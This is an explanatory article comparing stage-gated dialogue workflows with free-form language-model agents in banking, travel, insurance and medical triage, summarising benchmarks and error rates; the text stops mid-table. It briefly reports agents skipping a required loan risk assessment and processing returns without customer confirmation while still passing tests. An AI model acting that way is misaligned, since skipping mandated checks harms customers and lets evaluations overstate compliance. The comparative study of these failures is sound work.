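# Stage-Gated Dialogue Workflows and Free-Form Agents in High-Stakes Deployments

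## Stage-gated workflows and free-form agents explained

Banks, shops and hospitals use language models for conversations that must follow a procedure, such as checking a caller's identity before discussing the account. Developers build these systems in two broad ways. In a stage-gated workflow, a program outside the model defines the stages of the task and controls movement between them, while the model conducts the conversation within each stage. In a free-form agent, the model receives a goal, written instructions and a set of tools, and chooses its next step at every turn. The choice matters most where an organisation already has a standard operating procedure (SOP), a written sequence of steps, checks and exceptions that staff would otherwise follow.

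### What a free-form agent consists of

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. It stores nothing between calls, so a chat application resends the whole conversation each time it needs a reply. *Conversation Routines* (Robino, 2025) describes this history as the model's short-term memory. The history begins with the system prompt, text in which the developer sets out the model's role and the rules it should follow. The model usually picks its words with some randomness, so two customers with the same request can get different conversations.

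To let a model take actions such as booking a ticket, the developer gives it a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the values it needs. A tool call is the model's request to run one of these functions. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the history. Robino's train-booking assistant, for example, has one function that searches for stations and another that issues the ticket. Because every action passes through ordinary software, the developer can add a gate there, which is a check that must pass before an action or a move to the next stage takes effect.

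*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the loop that turns a model with tools into an agent. The model writes a thought (what it knows so far and what it should do next), then an action (a tool call), and then receives an observation (the tool's result). All of this goes into the context for the next round. In the paper's notation, an agent normally chooses each action from a set A, given the context so far. *ReAct* enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is everything the model can express in language. A thought is an action from L that changes nothing in the outside world and produces no observation, but it stays in the context and influences what comes next. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, says the loop's value is that the model can correct itself, using its next thought to take account of an unexpected tool result and change course without outside help.

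This loop has no stages. If a credit check must come before an approval, that rule exists only as text in the context, alongside everything the customer has typed.

### State machines

A state machine is a set of stages, called states, and the rules for moving between them. The textbook example is a subway turnstile, which has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile, and a push through an unlocked one locks it again. Pushing a locked turnstile does nothing. Specifying a state machine requires a list of states, the possible inputs, a start state, and a transition rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. A process that finishes also needs end states.

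In *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a transition rule δ chooses the next stage based on the current stage and the whole history of prompts, model replies and tool results: next stage = δ(current stage, history). On entering a stage, the program runs a fixed list of operations, typically sending the model an instruction written for that stage and executing the command the model returns. The program then applies δ to choose the next stage. A cap on the number of transitions prevents the process from looping forever.

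The rule δ can be a plain text match, such as looking for the word "Error" in a tool's output, or another call to a language model, for example to assess from the history whether the problem has been solved. A text match always maps the same output to the same stage. If δ is a model call, the program still fixes which stages exist, but the model's output determines which one comes next.

Papers use "state", "node" and "phase" for roughly what this account calls a stage. They also differ in the workflow structures they allow. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) uses customer-service procedures of 14 to 55 nodes. Its travel-booking procedure can loop back from assessing a request to gathering more information, and the procedures' end states include abandonment and escalation as well as success. Other designers forbid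 loops, which makes every path easy to enumerate but makes it harder to accommodate a customer who changes their mind.

### One loan application in both designs

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a loan application with five steps: identity check, credit check, financial assessment, risk assessment and decision. Its version of the stage-gated design uses an orchestrator, a program that tracks the current stage and gives the model that stage's instructions.

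Suppose an applicant has reached risk assessment. The model's prompt describes this stage and its steps, and the model has one tool, which takes the applicant's ID and a financial status of "Good", "Fair" or "Poor". The model words the questions, fills in the values and calls the tool, which returns a risk level of "acceptable" or "high". After that, the model has no influence over the route. Ordinary code in the orchestrator sends the applicant to a different stage for each risk level and replaces the model's prompt and list of tools. If the applicant pleads for immediate approval during risk assessment, the model may reply sympathetically, but it cannot approve the application because it has no function for doing so.

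A free-form agent handling the same application has the goal, the lender's rules and every tool from the first message, including the tool that records an approval. After each reply or tool result, it decides what to do next. It can answer a question about repayments halfway through the credit check and then resume, or return to an earlier step when two answers conflict. It can also skip the risk assessment and go straight to approval, which Balaji and colleagues give as their example of a non-compliant agent. Because the applicant gets the loan, a test that checked only whether the customer reached their goal would count the conversation as a success.

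The gates in the stage-gated version control the order of actions but do not guarantee correct decisions. The model can still wrongly tell an applicant that the loan is as good as approved, and the gates do not check the values that go into a tool. Balaji and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which the applicant gives a credit score of 720 and the agent reports an analysis of 700, an example value from the tool's description. The same error occurred in the design with the full procedure in the prompt and in the staged design, even though the staged conversation followed every step in the right order.

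### The range between the extremes

Many systems fall between these two. The table orders five designs by how much the model controls, using the loan application as the example for each.

| Design | What the model sees | What the model may do | Who picks the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Nothing, as the design needs no language model | Nothing | Code, from key presses or expected words |
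| Code-driven stages with model-written replies | The current stage and its tools | Word the replies and call that stage's tools | Code, from tool results or recorded answers |
| Model-chosen transitions | The current stage and the possible next ones | Also choose among those next stages | A model, from options in the procedure |
| Whole-procedure prompt | All five stages and all tools | Call any tool at any time | The model, following the written procedure |
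| Free-form agent | A goal, rules and all tools | Call any tool at any time | The model, by its own judgement |

*SmartState* (Armstrong, Klusty and colleagues, 2024) describes a clinical example of code-driven stages, a system that exchanges text messages with participants in medical studies. In a trial of time-restricted eating, the state machine accepts a message that a participant has finished eating for the day only after a message that they have started. A language model helps interpret participants' messages but does not control the protocol. It turns free-text answers into structured data, and a program checks whether each answer is adequate before moving to the next question. After three inadequate answers, the system alerts a member of staff.

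Designs with model-chosen transitions vary more. In *Agent-S* (2025), a dedicated model reads the written procedure and a record of what has happened so far, then picks the next action. The procedure can be indented plain text. Dennis and colleagues built an orchestrator that follows a graph and makes an extra model call wherever the path branches. *SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose the branch, but a program restricts its tools to those attached to the next permitted steps. If each branch uses a different tool, the model's tool call also shows which branch it has taken. If two branches share a tool, the model first picks a branch by calling a dummy function that stands for it.

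In a whole-procedure prompt, the developer writes the complete procedure into the model's instructions and relies on the model to follow it. Balaji and colleagues do this with if-then sentences: if the identity status equals "valid", the section below is "accessible", and otherwise it is not. These sentences are worded like a gate, but the tools in later sections remain available whatever the identity check returns. Robino acknowledges that the model may not follow the procedure strictly, quoting OpenAI's documentation on "soft" adherence, which lets the model steer a conversation out of dead ends. A whole-procedure prompt is technically a free-form agent whose instructions spell out every step. The separate name is useful because many controlled comparisons in this field test stages against this design, and an agent with only a goal and a few rules might do much worse or much better.

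Even free-form agents can have some gates. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that deal with simulated shop and airline customers under a written policy. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules. For example, a booking returns an error if the payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules, such as how many free bags a passenger may take, appear only in the policy text, and the agent has to apply them itself. The number of gates therefore varies among systems of the same type as well as between types, so the labels "stage-gated" and "free-form" are less informative than they look.

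Choosing the next step is also separate from making the decision the customer cares about. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) includes a loan workflow in which one agent computes a credit score, with payment history counting for 35% and debt relative to income for 30%. Its instructions prohibit it from approving or rejecting the loan, because a separate gateway does that. In the credit system *CredWise* (2026), a separate risk model produces the probability of default, and the agent layer gathers that figure, the relevant policy passages and a summary for a human reviewer.

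### From telephone menus to models inside state machines

Scripted systems are by far the oldest. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, matched patterns in what people typed and replied by rule. In 1977 the travel-planning system GUS introduced frames, which are forms with slots for items such as departure city and date. According to *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), frames dominated commercial dialogue systems for over 30 years and reached phone assistants such as Apple's Siri around 2010. The early commercial versions asked questions until every slot was full, queried a database and reported back. Telephone menus sent callers through fixed decision trees, and course slides from AUEB, a university in Athens, describe many practical dialogue systems as finite-state machines that spoke a prompt and listened for particular words. Language models removed the need to anticipate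 those words. They also made it possible to drop the script, as the agent loop of 2022 did. Within two years Wu and colleagues were putting models back inside state machines, arguing that a model can't be expected to always judge its own progress correctly. Dennis and colleagues now argue that recent models have made the outer program unnecessary for procedural conversations.

### High stakes and repeated success

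*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the typical failures of customer-service agents: wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misread intentions. In a clothes shop, these mostly lead to a refund. The same failures become high-stakes when the action is irreversible, as with a payment to the wrong account or a dose already taken. Legal duties also raise the stakes, because a lender that skips a required risk assessment has breached its duty even if the applicant would have passed. The stakes are also higher when users are vulnerable, since a patient in distress or a borrower short of money may be unable to notice a mistake and challenge it.

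In settings like these, an average success rate is a poor guide because small error rates accumulate. Five steps in a row at 90% accuracy will fail over 40% of the time, according to an O'Reilly opinion article that dismisses prompt-only designs as "prompt and pray". To measure reliability across repetitions of a whole task, rather than steps within one, the τ-bench team proposed pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all of k separate attempts. If every task succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, pass^4 is 0.9^4, or about 66%, and pass^8 is about 43%.

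The similarly named pass@k, which comes from code generation, measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The same agent would score 99.99% on pass@4. A programmer can keep a working solution and discard the failed ones, but a bank's failed attempts affect its customers.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, compute C(c, k) / C(n, k), and average over tasks. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A task with six successes in eight runs gets 15/70 for k = 4, or about 21%. Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth averages 90% and also has a pass^4 of 90%. The 66% figure is the lowest possible pass^4 for a 90% average, and it applies when every task has the same 90% success rate. Researchers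 still use the measure, for instance in *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents.

In τ-bench, an attempt passes if the database ends in the right state and the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still pass. A high pass^k on such a test shows that the agent reliably reaches the right result, but whether it followed the procedure has to be measured separately.

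### What a fair comparison holds equal

To test whether stages help, an experimenter has to change how the conversation is controlled and keep everything else the same. Dennis and colleagues report using the same model, procedure and test scenarios for both designs. The simulated customers also work from the same descriptions, although their exact words depend on how each conversation unfolds.

It is hard to compare a staged system and a free-form agent that follow the same procedure, because building a state machine makes people think about the procedure. When Wu and colleagues tested both on database queries, the example conversations for their free-form baseline began by guessing at a query and hitting an error, while their stages began by looking up which tables existed. They rewrote the baseline's examples in the better order and tested it again. With the older GPT-3.5 model, this change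 alone closed about half of the gap to the staged system, but with GPT-4 it closed none. Without the extra baseline, they would have credited the stages with some of the benefit of a better plan.

Both designs should have the same functions available over the whole task, but a staged system may show the model only a few at a time, and that restriction is part of what the experiment tests. The staged system of Balaji and colleagues differs from their whole-procedure prompt in three ways: code chooses the next stage, the prompt covers only the current stage, and the tool list is limited to that stage. Their comparison can show that the three changes help together, but not which of them is responsible. Dennis and colleagues also shorten the prompt to the current stage, but a model call makes the choice at each branch. Both teams call their staged system orchestrated, but a result about one may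 not apply to the other.

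## Who chooses the next step: the program or the model

At certain points in a branching procedure, the next step depends on what has just happened. For example, a travel agent should ask for any missing trip details before presenting options. The orchestrator chooses the next step in a stage-gated workflow, while the model chooses it as it writes its reply if the prompt contains the whole procedure. Two research teams published controlled comparisons of these designs in January and April 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

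### One procedure in two forms

The travel-booking procedure of Dennis and colleagues has 14 nodes, three of which are decision hubs, meaning nodes with several ways out. At the hub labelled ASSESS, the agent needs a destination, dates, the number of travellers and a budget range. Four routes lead from it, for missing information, unclear information, complete information, and a customer who wants to stop.

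The team built the orchestrated version in LangGraph, a widely used programming framework that represents an agent as a graph. When the orchestrator reaches ASSESS, it adds that node's instructions to the model's prompt, and the model writes a reply. The program then uses another model call to read the conversation and return the label of one route, such as "info_complete", which determines the next node.

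For the whole-procedure version, the team wrote all 14 nodes into the prompt as numbered steps, using about 6,000 characters. Under step 3, ASSESS, they instructed the model to go to step 4 if information is missing, to step 6 if it is complete, and so on. They also instructed it to work out from the conversation which step it has reached, which it must do again for every reply because no program records the position.

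The two designs therefore handle mistakes differently. If an orchestrator's routing call misreads the customer, the model receives the wrong node's instructions until a later route leads back. A model with the whole procedure can also misread the customer, but no program stores the mistake, so the model has a chance to correct it at the next message. But no program stores the customer's correct place in the procedure either, so the model may let a customer skip ahead if they ask.

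*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a program should choose the next step. Looping, branching and sequencing must happen exactly as specified, and a few lines of ordinary code can do that every time. Understanding language and making judgement calls have no single correct output, so they suit a model. On this view, putting a model in charge of the sequence is a category error that better models will not fix, because a system that samples its output cannot guarantee the order of its steps.

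Customer conversations blur this division. Code can check whether a risk level equals "acceptable", but a model has to interpret whether a traveller has rejected the options or only asked a question about them. The program can control that branch only by acting on the model's interpretation. All three travel hubs work this way, whereas every branch in the loan application of Balaji and colleagues depends on a value that a tool has returned.

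### Fewer failures without an orchestrator

Dennis and colleagues gave both designs the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. They tested three procedures, which were travel booking and technical support for Zoom, with 14 nodes each, and insurance claims, with 55 nodes and six decision hubs. They ran 200 conversations for each combination of design and procedure, 1,200 in all. Another Claude model played the customer from a short description of the person's situation and temperament, without seeing the procedure. The agents had no tools and could only talk to the customer.

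A Claude model then judged each conversation without knowing which design had produced it. It gave scores from 1 to 5 for task success, accuracy with the customer's information, consistency, handling of changes, and naturalness. The team counted a conversation as a failure if it scored 3 or lower for task success. The scoring instructions define a 3 as a conversation that trailed off without a clear end.

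| Measure | Design | Travel booking | Zoom support | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed conversations | Orchestrator | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| | Whole-procedure prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Model calls per conversation | Orchestrator | 10.8 | 9.4 | 17.3 |
| | Whole-procedure prompt | 8.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Tokens per conversation | Orchestrator | 17,645 | 12,517 | 42,876 |
| | Whole-procedure prompt | 27,687 | 21,429 | 68,132 |
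| Cost per conversation | Orchestrator | $0.077 | $0.054 | $0.174 |
| | Whole-procedure prompt | $0.103 | $0.076 | $0.223 |

The whole-procedure prompt also scored higher on all five criteria in all three procedures. It made fewer calls but cost 30 to 40% more, or about five cents more per insurance claim, because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word) and every call has to resend the complete procedure. Its conversations were shorter too, averaging 19.0 turns on insurance claims instead of 26.4.

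The orchestrated travel conversations went wrong in two main ways. Some jumped to an end state before the customer had what they needed. Others went back and forth between assessing the request and gathering information, and in one of these the agent asked the same question three times before offering any options. In insurance, early mistakes caused later ones. If the router misclassified the type of claim, the agent asked the wrong questions, reached the wrong decision on coverage and left the claim unresolved. One customer who had hit a deer gave all the details and got an explanation of the timeline. The program then moved to a coverage stage, so the customer had to answer the same questions again, and the conversation never reached a settlement.

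The team traces such failures to three weaknesses of the architecture. The router can misread the conversation and fall back on a default route, several routes can fit at once, and a node's instructions can clash with what the customer has just said. The published prompts suggest another weakness, specific to this build. The instructions for ASSESS already require the model to judge whether the information is complete and respond accordingly, but the routing call then makes the same judgement again. If the reply presents options and the router returns "missing_info", the customer sees the options and then a question they have already answered. Choosing the route before writing the reply would avoid this contradiction.

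Dennis and colleagues also argue that orchestration fragments the model's reasoning, because each reply comes from one node's instructions. Their sample conversations support this less well than their averages do. In the Zoom example, the whole-procedure agent suggests checking the Mac's microphone permission, and that solves the problem. The orchestrated agent suggests the same check, but the simulated customer answers that the browser already has permission. The team blames the orchestrator for never finding the cause, but the simulated customer in effect had a different fault. Such chance differences should even out over 200 conversations, so they do not undermine the failure rates.

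A Claude judge might prefer the looser prose that Claude writes without stage instructions. To test this, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations on the same criteria. The whole-procedure prompt scored significantly higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the orchestrator in none. The whole-procedure prompt scored higher on task success, accuracy and consistency in every procedure. The gap in naturalness nearly disappeared. Although Claude had been told that a 5 should be rare, it gave the whole-procedure conversations an average of 5.00 in all three procedures, while GPT-4.1 gave both designs about 4. The orchestrator scored slightly but not significantly higher on handling changes in the Zoom and insurance procedures.

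The direction of the result therefore looks solid, but its size is less certain. For task success in travel booking, GPT-4.1 gave the orchestrated conversations an average score of 4.69, while Claude gave them 4.17. The 24% failure rate is probably due partly to Claude's harsh scoring of weak endings.

### More reliable tool use with an orchestrator

Balaji and colleagues at Observe.AI, which supplies AI agents to contact centres, built JourneyBench, a benchmark of 703 simulated conversations about loan applications, telecoms and online shopping. A language model drafted ten procedures, and five contact-centre staff checked each one for logic, coherence and difficulty. All five approved four of the procedures, and the team used three. A program then listed every path through each procedure and, for each path, fixed the tools' answers in advance so that they led down it. If a path required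 a value above five, for instance, the tool would return six. Each conversation therefore has exactly one correct sequence of tool calls.

The team's measure, the User Journey Coverage Score, compares the agent's tool calls with that sequence. A conversation scores 0 if any call is missing, extra or out of order. If the sequence matches, the conversation's score is

correct input values ÷ expected input values,

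and the benchmark score is the average over all conversations. Suppose the procedure calls for three tool calls with five input values between them. An agent that makes the three calls in order but gets one value wrong scores 0.8. An agent that gets all five values right and makes one unnecessary call scores 0. What the agent says to the customer does not count at all.

GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the whole-procedure prompt and 0.717 with stage-by-stage control. The smaller and cheaper GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.437 to 0.649, which put it ahead of GPT-4o with the whole-procedure prompt. These scores are averages across three kinds of conversation: those where everything works, those where a tool returns an error, and those where the customer lacks information the procedure requires.

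| Model | All goes well: prompt | All goes well: stages | Tool fails: prompt | Tool fails: stages | Input missing: prompt | Input missing: stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.326 | 0.816 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 | 0.504 | 0.285 | 0.776 | 0.240 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.345 | 0.256 | 0.332 |

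The two GPT models gained nothing from the stages in smooth conversations, and almost all of their improvement came from disturbed ones. The two weaker models gained even in smooth conversations, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's score more than doubled.

This pattern arises partly because the simulated customer's instructions let it move on to the next task if an error prevents the agent from finishing the current one. After a tool fails, the customer therefore soon asks for a step that the procedure no longer permits. In one telecoms conversation, identity verification fails and the customer then asks whether there is an outage in the Downtown area. The agent with the whole procedure reports an outage. The staged agent replies that it has no tool to check, which is true because the orchestrator has not reached the stage that contains the tool.

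The staged agent is right by the benchmark's rules, but many customers would prefer the other agent, and a network outage in a city district is hardly confidential. In a loan application, though, the other agent's behaviour would mean pulling the credit report of someone whose identity the lender had failed to confirm. The score measures how well an agent follows the procedure, and whether following it is worthwhile depends on why the steps are in that order.

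The test also suits the staged design when a tool fails. After a failure, the expected sequence leaves out all the calls that can no longer happen, so an agent that stops gets full marks for the rest of the conversation, and a staged agent can do little except stop. This is probably why staged GPT-4o-mini scored higher when a tool failed (0.816) than when everything worked (0.718). The wording of the whole-procedure prompt may have hurt the other design, because it includes several instructions to proceed if the user requests it, and the users in these conversations do.

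Missing information remained hard for both designs. The simulated customers caused some of the errors by occasionally making up a value they were not supposed to have. In one case, the customer chose to pay by credit card although the scenario gave them no payment method, and the agent validated the order, as any shop would.

All four models date from 2024, and the team reports that the cost of the experiments, about $389, limited how many it could test. The team left out agents that write down their reasoning before each step because they were too slow for live customer support. Observe.AI uses the staged design in production to handle more than 6,000 calls a day, converting speech to text and back, which shows that the design is practical at scale. The team does not report how often those calls depart from the procedure or how a whole-procedure prompt would do on the same calls, so the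 deployment adds little to the comparison.

### How routing errors compound

If a conversation depends on six routing choices and each is right 97% of the time, all six will be right about 83% of the time (0.97^6). The orchestrator's success rate on insurance claims, a procedure with six decision hubs, was also 83%. This match does not establish that compounding errors explain the result, because Dennis and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of individual routing choices, and a conversation can skip a hub or pass through it several times.

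Their call counts allow a rough check of whether routing errors alone could explain the failures. Subtracting one call for each agent reply leaves about 3.6 routing calls in an average orchestrated insurance conversation and about two in travel booking. To produce the 24% failure rate in travel through routing errors alone, the model would have to choose wrongly on 13% of routing calls. That seems high for a model of this quality choosing among four to six labels. The whole-procedure prompt also failed on 11.5% of travel conversations, and it makes no routing calls. Some of the orchestrator's failures must have other causes, such as instructions that end a conversation too early or the double judgement at each hub.

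Medicine offers better evidence on the accuracy of single steps. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used 100 charts from an American Medical Association guide that lead a patient through yes-or-no questions to advice such as seeing a doctor. GPT-4o-mini interpreted 37,200 synthetic patient replies, some of them vague or off the subject, and handled 99.1% acceptably. At that rate, the chance of completing ten questions with no unacceptable step is 91%. For short, blunt replies the rate was 98.1%, which lowers the chance over ten questions to 83%.

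These rates are high partly because the program moves on only when the model reports a definite answer. If the patient "guesses so", the system asks again. The researchers count a wrong interpretation as acceptable if the model has also marked it uncertain, because the system then asks another question instead of taking the wrong branch. An extra question is usually better than an error that would carry through the rest of the chart.

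The system's weakest step is choosing a chart, which it does before asking the first question. It picked the correct chart for 84.7% of opening complaints, often confusing related symptoms such as chest pain and shortness of breath. With a 99.1% success rate on each of ten questions, the chance of choosing the right chart and completing it without a serious error is about 77%. Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients the three most likely charts, which include the right one 95.3% of the time.

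Code that reads a tool's output adds no routing error of its own, though it can still take the wrong branch if the model entered a wrong value. When a model chooses the next step, the multiplication also assumes that no mistake is repaired. That is nearly true for an orchestrator with no route back, but too pessimistic for a model that can see the whole procedure, because it can notice from an annoyed reply that it asked the wrong thing. Compounding is therefore a stronger argument against letting a model choose transitions in a rigid graph than against letting it follow a written procedure on its own.

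### Why the two comparisons disagree

An orchestrator can perform well even when a model chooses its transitions. The orchestrator that lost used a model for this and the one that won used code, so the extra model call may have caused the loss, but in a third comparison model-chosen transitions won by a wide margin. *Arbor* (Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a triage system at the health company Sword Health. The study also used LangGraph, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of its ten models. With the whole decision tree in the prompt, Sonnet 4.5 reached the correct node on 43.3% of turns. When the program fetched only the routes leading out of the current node and a model call chose among them, it reached the correct node on 91.1%.

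The two LangGraph systems differ in how they route and, above all, in the size of their procedures. Sword Health's program makes the routing call first, then passes the router's reasoning to the call that writes the message, so the reply and the route come from the same judgement. The router can also answer "stay" when the patient has not said enough. Sword Health's procedure has 449 nodes and takes up about 120,000 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for the insurance procedure of Dennis and colleagues. They claim only to cover procedures that fit comfortably in the prompt, and they name competition for space as a possible limit for much larger ones. The orchestrator's cost advantage is also larger at Sword Health's scale. Averaged over the ten models, a turn cost $0.012 with the orchestrator and $0.166 with the whole tree. Speed varied by model, and Sonnet 4.5 took almost twice as long with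 the orchestrator, at 17.8 seconds a turn against 9.1.

The triage figures are for single turns of 20 recorded conversations between patients and clinicians. These are more realistic than simulated chats, but they were an easier test for both designs because a wrong choice on one turn did not affect the test of the next. The conversations averaged 8.7 decision points. If errors were independent, about 44% of conversations would follow the reference path from start to finish at 91.1% per turn, and fewer than one in a thousand would at 43.3%. Some of the errors are harmless, because the evaluation counted asking for clarification as wrong whenever the reference path moved on. Silva and colleagues are also testing their own company's product. Even so, a gap of 48 points with the same model and framework is hard to reconcile with the idea that letting the model choose transitions is itself the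 problem.

Improvements in models explain part of the conflict. Dennis and colleagues suggest that orchestration may have been necessary for earlier models and no longer is. In the triage test, stronger reasoning narrowed the gap. With the whole tree, GPT-5 placed 62.8% of turns correctly at minimal reasoning and 82.8% at high. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 83.9% with the whole tree and 90.9% with the orchestrator, a far smaller difference than Sonnet 4.5's. None of the ten models did better with the whole tree than the leading models did with stages.

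Current models still make procedural errors when given the whole procedure. *SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models the complete graph of a customer-service procedure as text and checked their classifications, paths and actions at several points in each conversation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 72.1 out of 100 for following the logic, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1. In the more complex procedures, models often classified the customer's situation correctly and then took the wrong action. Scores fell in most scenarios after about the tenth turn, and aggressive or evasive customers lowered them further, although the replies stayed polite. The benchmark has no staged version, so it can't show that an orchestrator would have prevented these errors.

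Stages can help strong models and hurt weak ones, contrary to the simple view that they do the opposite. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) converted banking procedures into a kind of program and showed models either all of it or only the part in use. Showing one part at a time raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 86.4% to 92.8% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 75.2% to 48.8%. Another strong model, Qwen3.7-Plus, also gained across seven areas of work, though not significantly in banking alone.

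GPT-4o-mini is the same model that gained 21 points from stages in JourneyBench. The difference is in how the two systems tracked progress through the workflow. In JourneyBench, code recorded the position and chose the next stage. In the banking system, the model had to report through a special tool that it was starting a check, returning a result or selecting a branch, and the program did not block actions taken out of order. A weak model that fails to make these reports is then shown the wrong instructions. The benchmarks are too different for an exact comparison, but weak models seem to benefit when a program tracks their progress and do worse when they have to report it themselves.

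The banking study is also relevant to the claim that showing a model one node at a time fragments its reasoning. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that put the current part at the top and left the complete program visible below it. For the strong model, this recovered most of the improvement in correctly refusing requests, and hiding the rest of the program added a little more. Models of this quality therefore benefited mostly from having the current step made prominent, and they did well without seeing the rest of the procedure.

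The scoring methods differ as much as the systems do. A model judge may miss a skipped check if the conversation is pleasant and ends clearly, and the scoring instructions that Dennis and colleagues published for travel booking describe completion in general terms without listing the nodes. Strict matching of tool calls catches every omission but also lowers scores for harmless detours. Strict matching does not by itself favour staged workflows, because GPT-4o scored the same with both designs under that rule on the smooth conversations in JourneyBench.

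The evidence is best for disturbances, because Balaji and colleagues varied them while keeping the model, the two designs and the scoring the same. For GPT-4o, the advantage of stages rose from 0.002 when all went well to 0.346 when a tool failed. The abstract of *Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (2026) reports a similar tendency for an assistant that advises robot operators. The single prompt performed well on its own, but an agent with a state graph did better with ambiguous requests, incomplete actions and operator errors. In the travel and insurance conversations, customers could be vague or change their minds, but no tool could fail and no check could come back negative, so a gate had little to stop, while the drawbacks of routing remained.

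The two results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Stages help most when the next step depends on a recorded fact and the customer has a reason to push past it. If the next step depends on what the customer means and a capable model can hold the entire procedure, stages help least and can do harm. Both situations can occur in one service. For example, a lender could let code decide what follows a failed identity check and let the model choose the order of questions about income. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the work differently, using a separate verifier to track the workflow and tell the agent which steps it has missed.

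Neither team tested a current model with the whole procedure in its prompt, tools that sometimes fail, and strict matching of its actions. That combination would separate these explanations most clearly. I expect it would show a smaller gap than in JourneyBench, but still some gap, because the models in SAGE often classified a case correctly and then did the wrong thing.

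## Showing, telling or enforcing the state of a task

An orchestrator that records a customer's progress can show that record to the model, use it to instruct the model, or block any action that conflicts with it. The comparisons described so far changed several things at once. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) kept the model, the rules and the test conversations the same and varied only how strongly the record influenced the model.

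### The task-state machine

The tests imitate a purchasing project. A user gives the agent a plan of 5 to 18 steps, such as requesting quotes, choosing a vendor and placing the order, then asks for the steps one at a time, often out of order. Partway through, the user cancels one step and changes the prerequisites of others.

In the paper's notation, the task-state machine is G = (V, E, σ, α), where V is the set of steps, E contains a pair (u, v) whenever step v requires step u, σ gives each step's status, and α contains the finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered again. A step is cancelled if the user has withdrawn it, done if there is proof that the agent carried it out, blocked if a prerequisite is missing, and otherwise to do. When the user requests a step, the agent should carry it out exactly once if its status is to do or it is in α. Otherwise, it should only explain why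 it is not doing so. Several steps can be available at once, so the user can choose the order, unlike in the loan application described earlier, which has one current stage.

A receipt is the only proof that a step is complete. Each step in the plan has a completion code, and each user request gets a new work-order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a booking line that combines the two, such as "ref RC-4808/#W1941". The code identifies the step, and the number distinguishes a new execution from a copy of an old line. If the agent only writes that it has finished, the status doesn't change.

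*Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) applies a similar rule to computer-checked proofs. A proof task counts as complete only after the file compiles, and any later edit invalidates that result. However, a receipt shows only that the work passed a particular check. This system checks the target proof for unfinished parts but does not reject an unproved assumption added elsewhere in the file.

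The agent's own model, rather than a developer, extracts the task-state machine from the plan and updates it from the user's message about changes. On each request, another model call, the matcher, identifies which step the user means and whether they have told the agent to repeat it.

### Four conditions and six errors

In the transcript condition, the model sees the plan and the conversation so far and has to work out the state itself, as with a whole-procedure prompt. In the checklist condition, the program adds the status of every step to each user message. In the directive condition, it adds one instruction about the requested step, for example that the step is already done and the model should not repeat it. In the enforcement condition, the program also adds this instruction, but refuses to record a booking if the step is blocked, cancelled, or done with no order to repeat it. The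 model learns of a refusal at the next turn.

The checklist has a small advantage because it comes from the program that generated the test, so it is always right. The instructions and refusals rely on the extracted machine and the matcher, which can be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues sort every violation into six kinds.

| Error | What the agent does | Can refusals based on status stop it? |
|---|---|---|
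| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without an order to redo it | Yes |
| Superseded execution | Carries out a cancelled step | Yes |
| Premature execution | Carries out a step before its prerequisites | Yes, if the recorded prerequisites are right |
| Omission | Fails to carry out an available step on request | No |
| Unrequested execution | Carries out a different step from the one requested | Not if that step is available |
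| Refused redo | Declines to repeat a step that the user has ordered again | No |

Each conversation has 44 user turns. The traps include two requests for blocked steps, two new requests for finished steps, and a question about the cancelled step. One other turn is a genuine order to redo a step. A conversation counts as a strict success only if it contains none of the six errors, which a program checks by exact text matching. In the ten-step tests, the larger model handled 91% of the scored turns correctly in the transcript condition but completed only 38% of conversations without an error.

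The two main models were Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, and the newer but much smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Each cell in the table gives strict success over 128 conversations. "Reasoning" means the model reasons at length before each reply.

| Condition | 235B, 10 steps | 235B, 15 steps | 235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 35B, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
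| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
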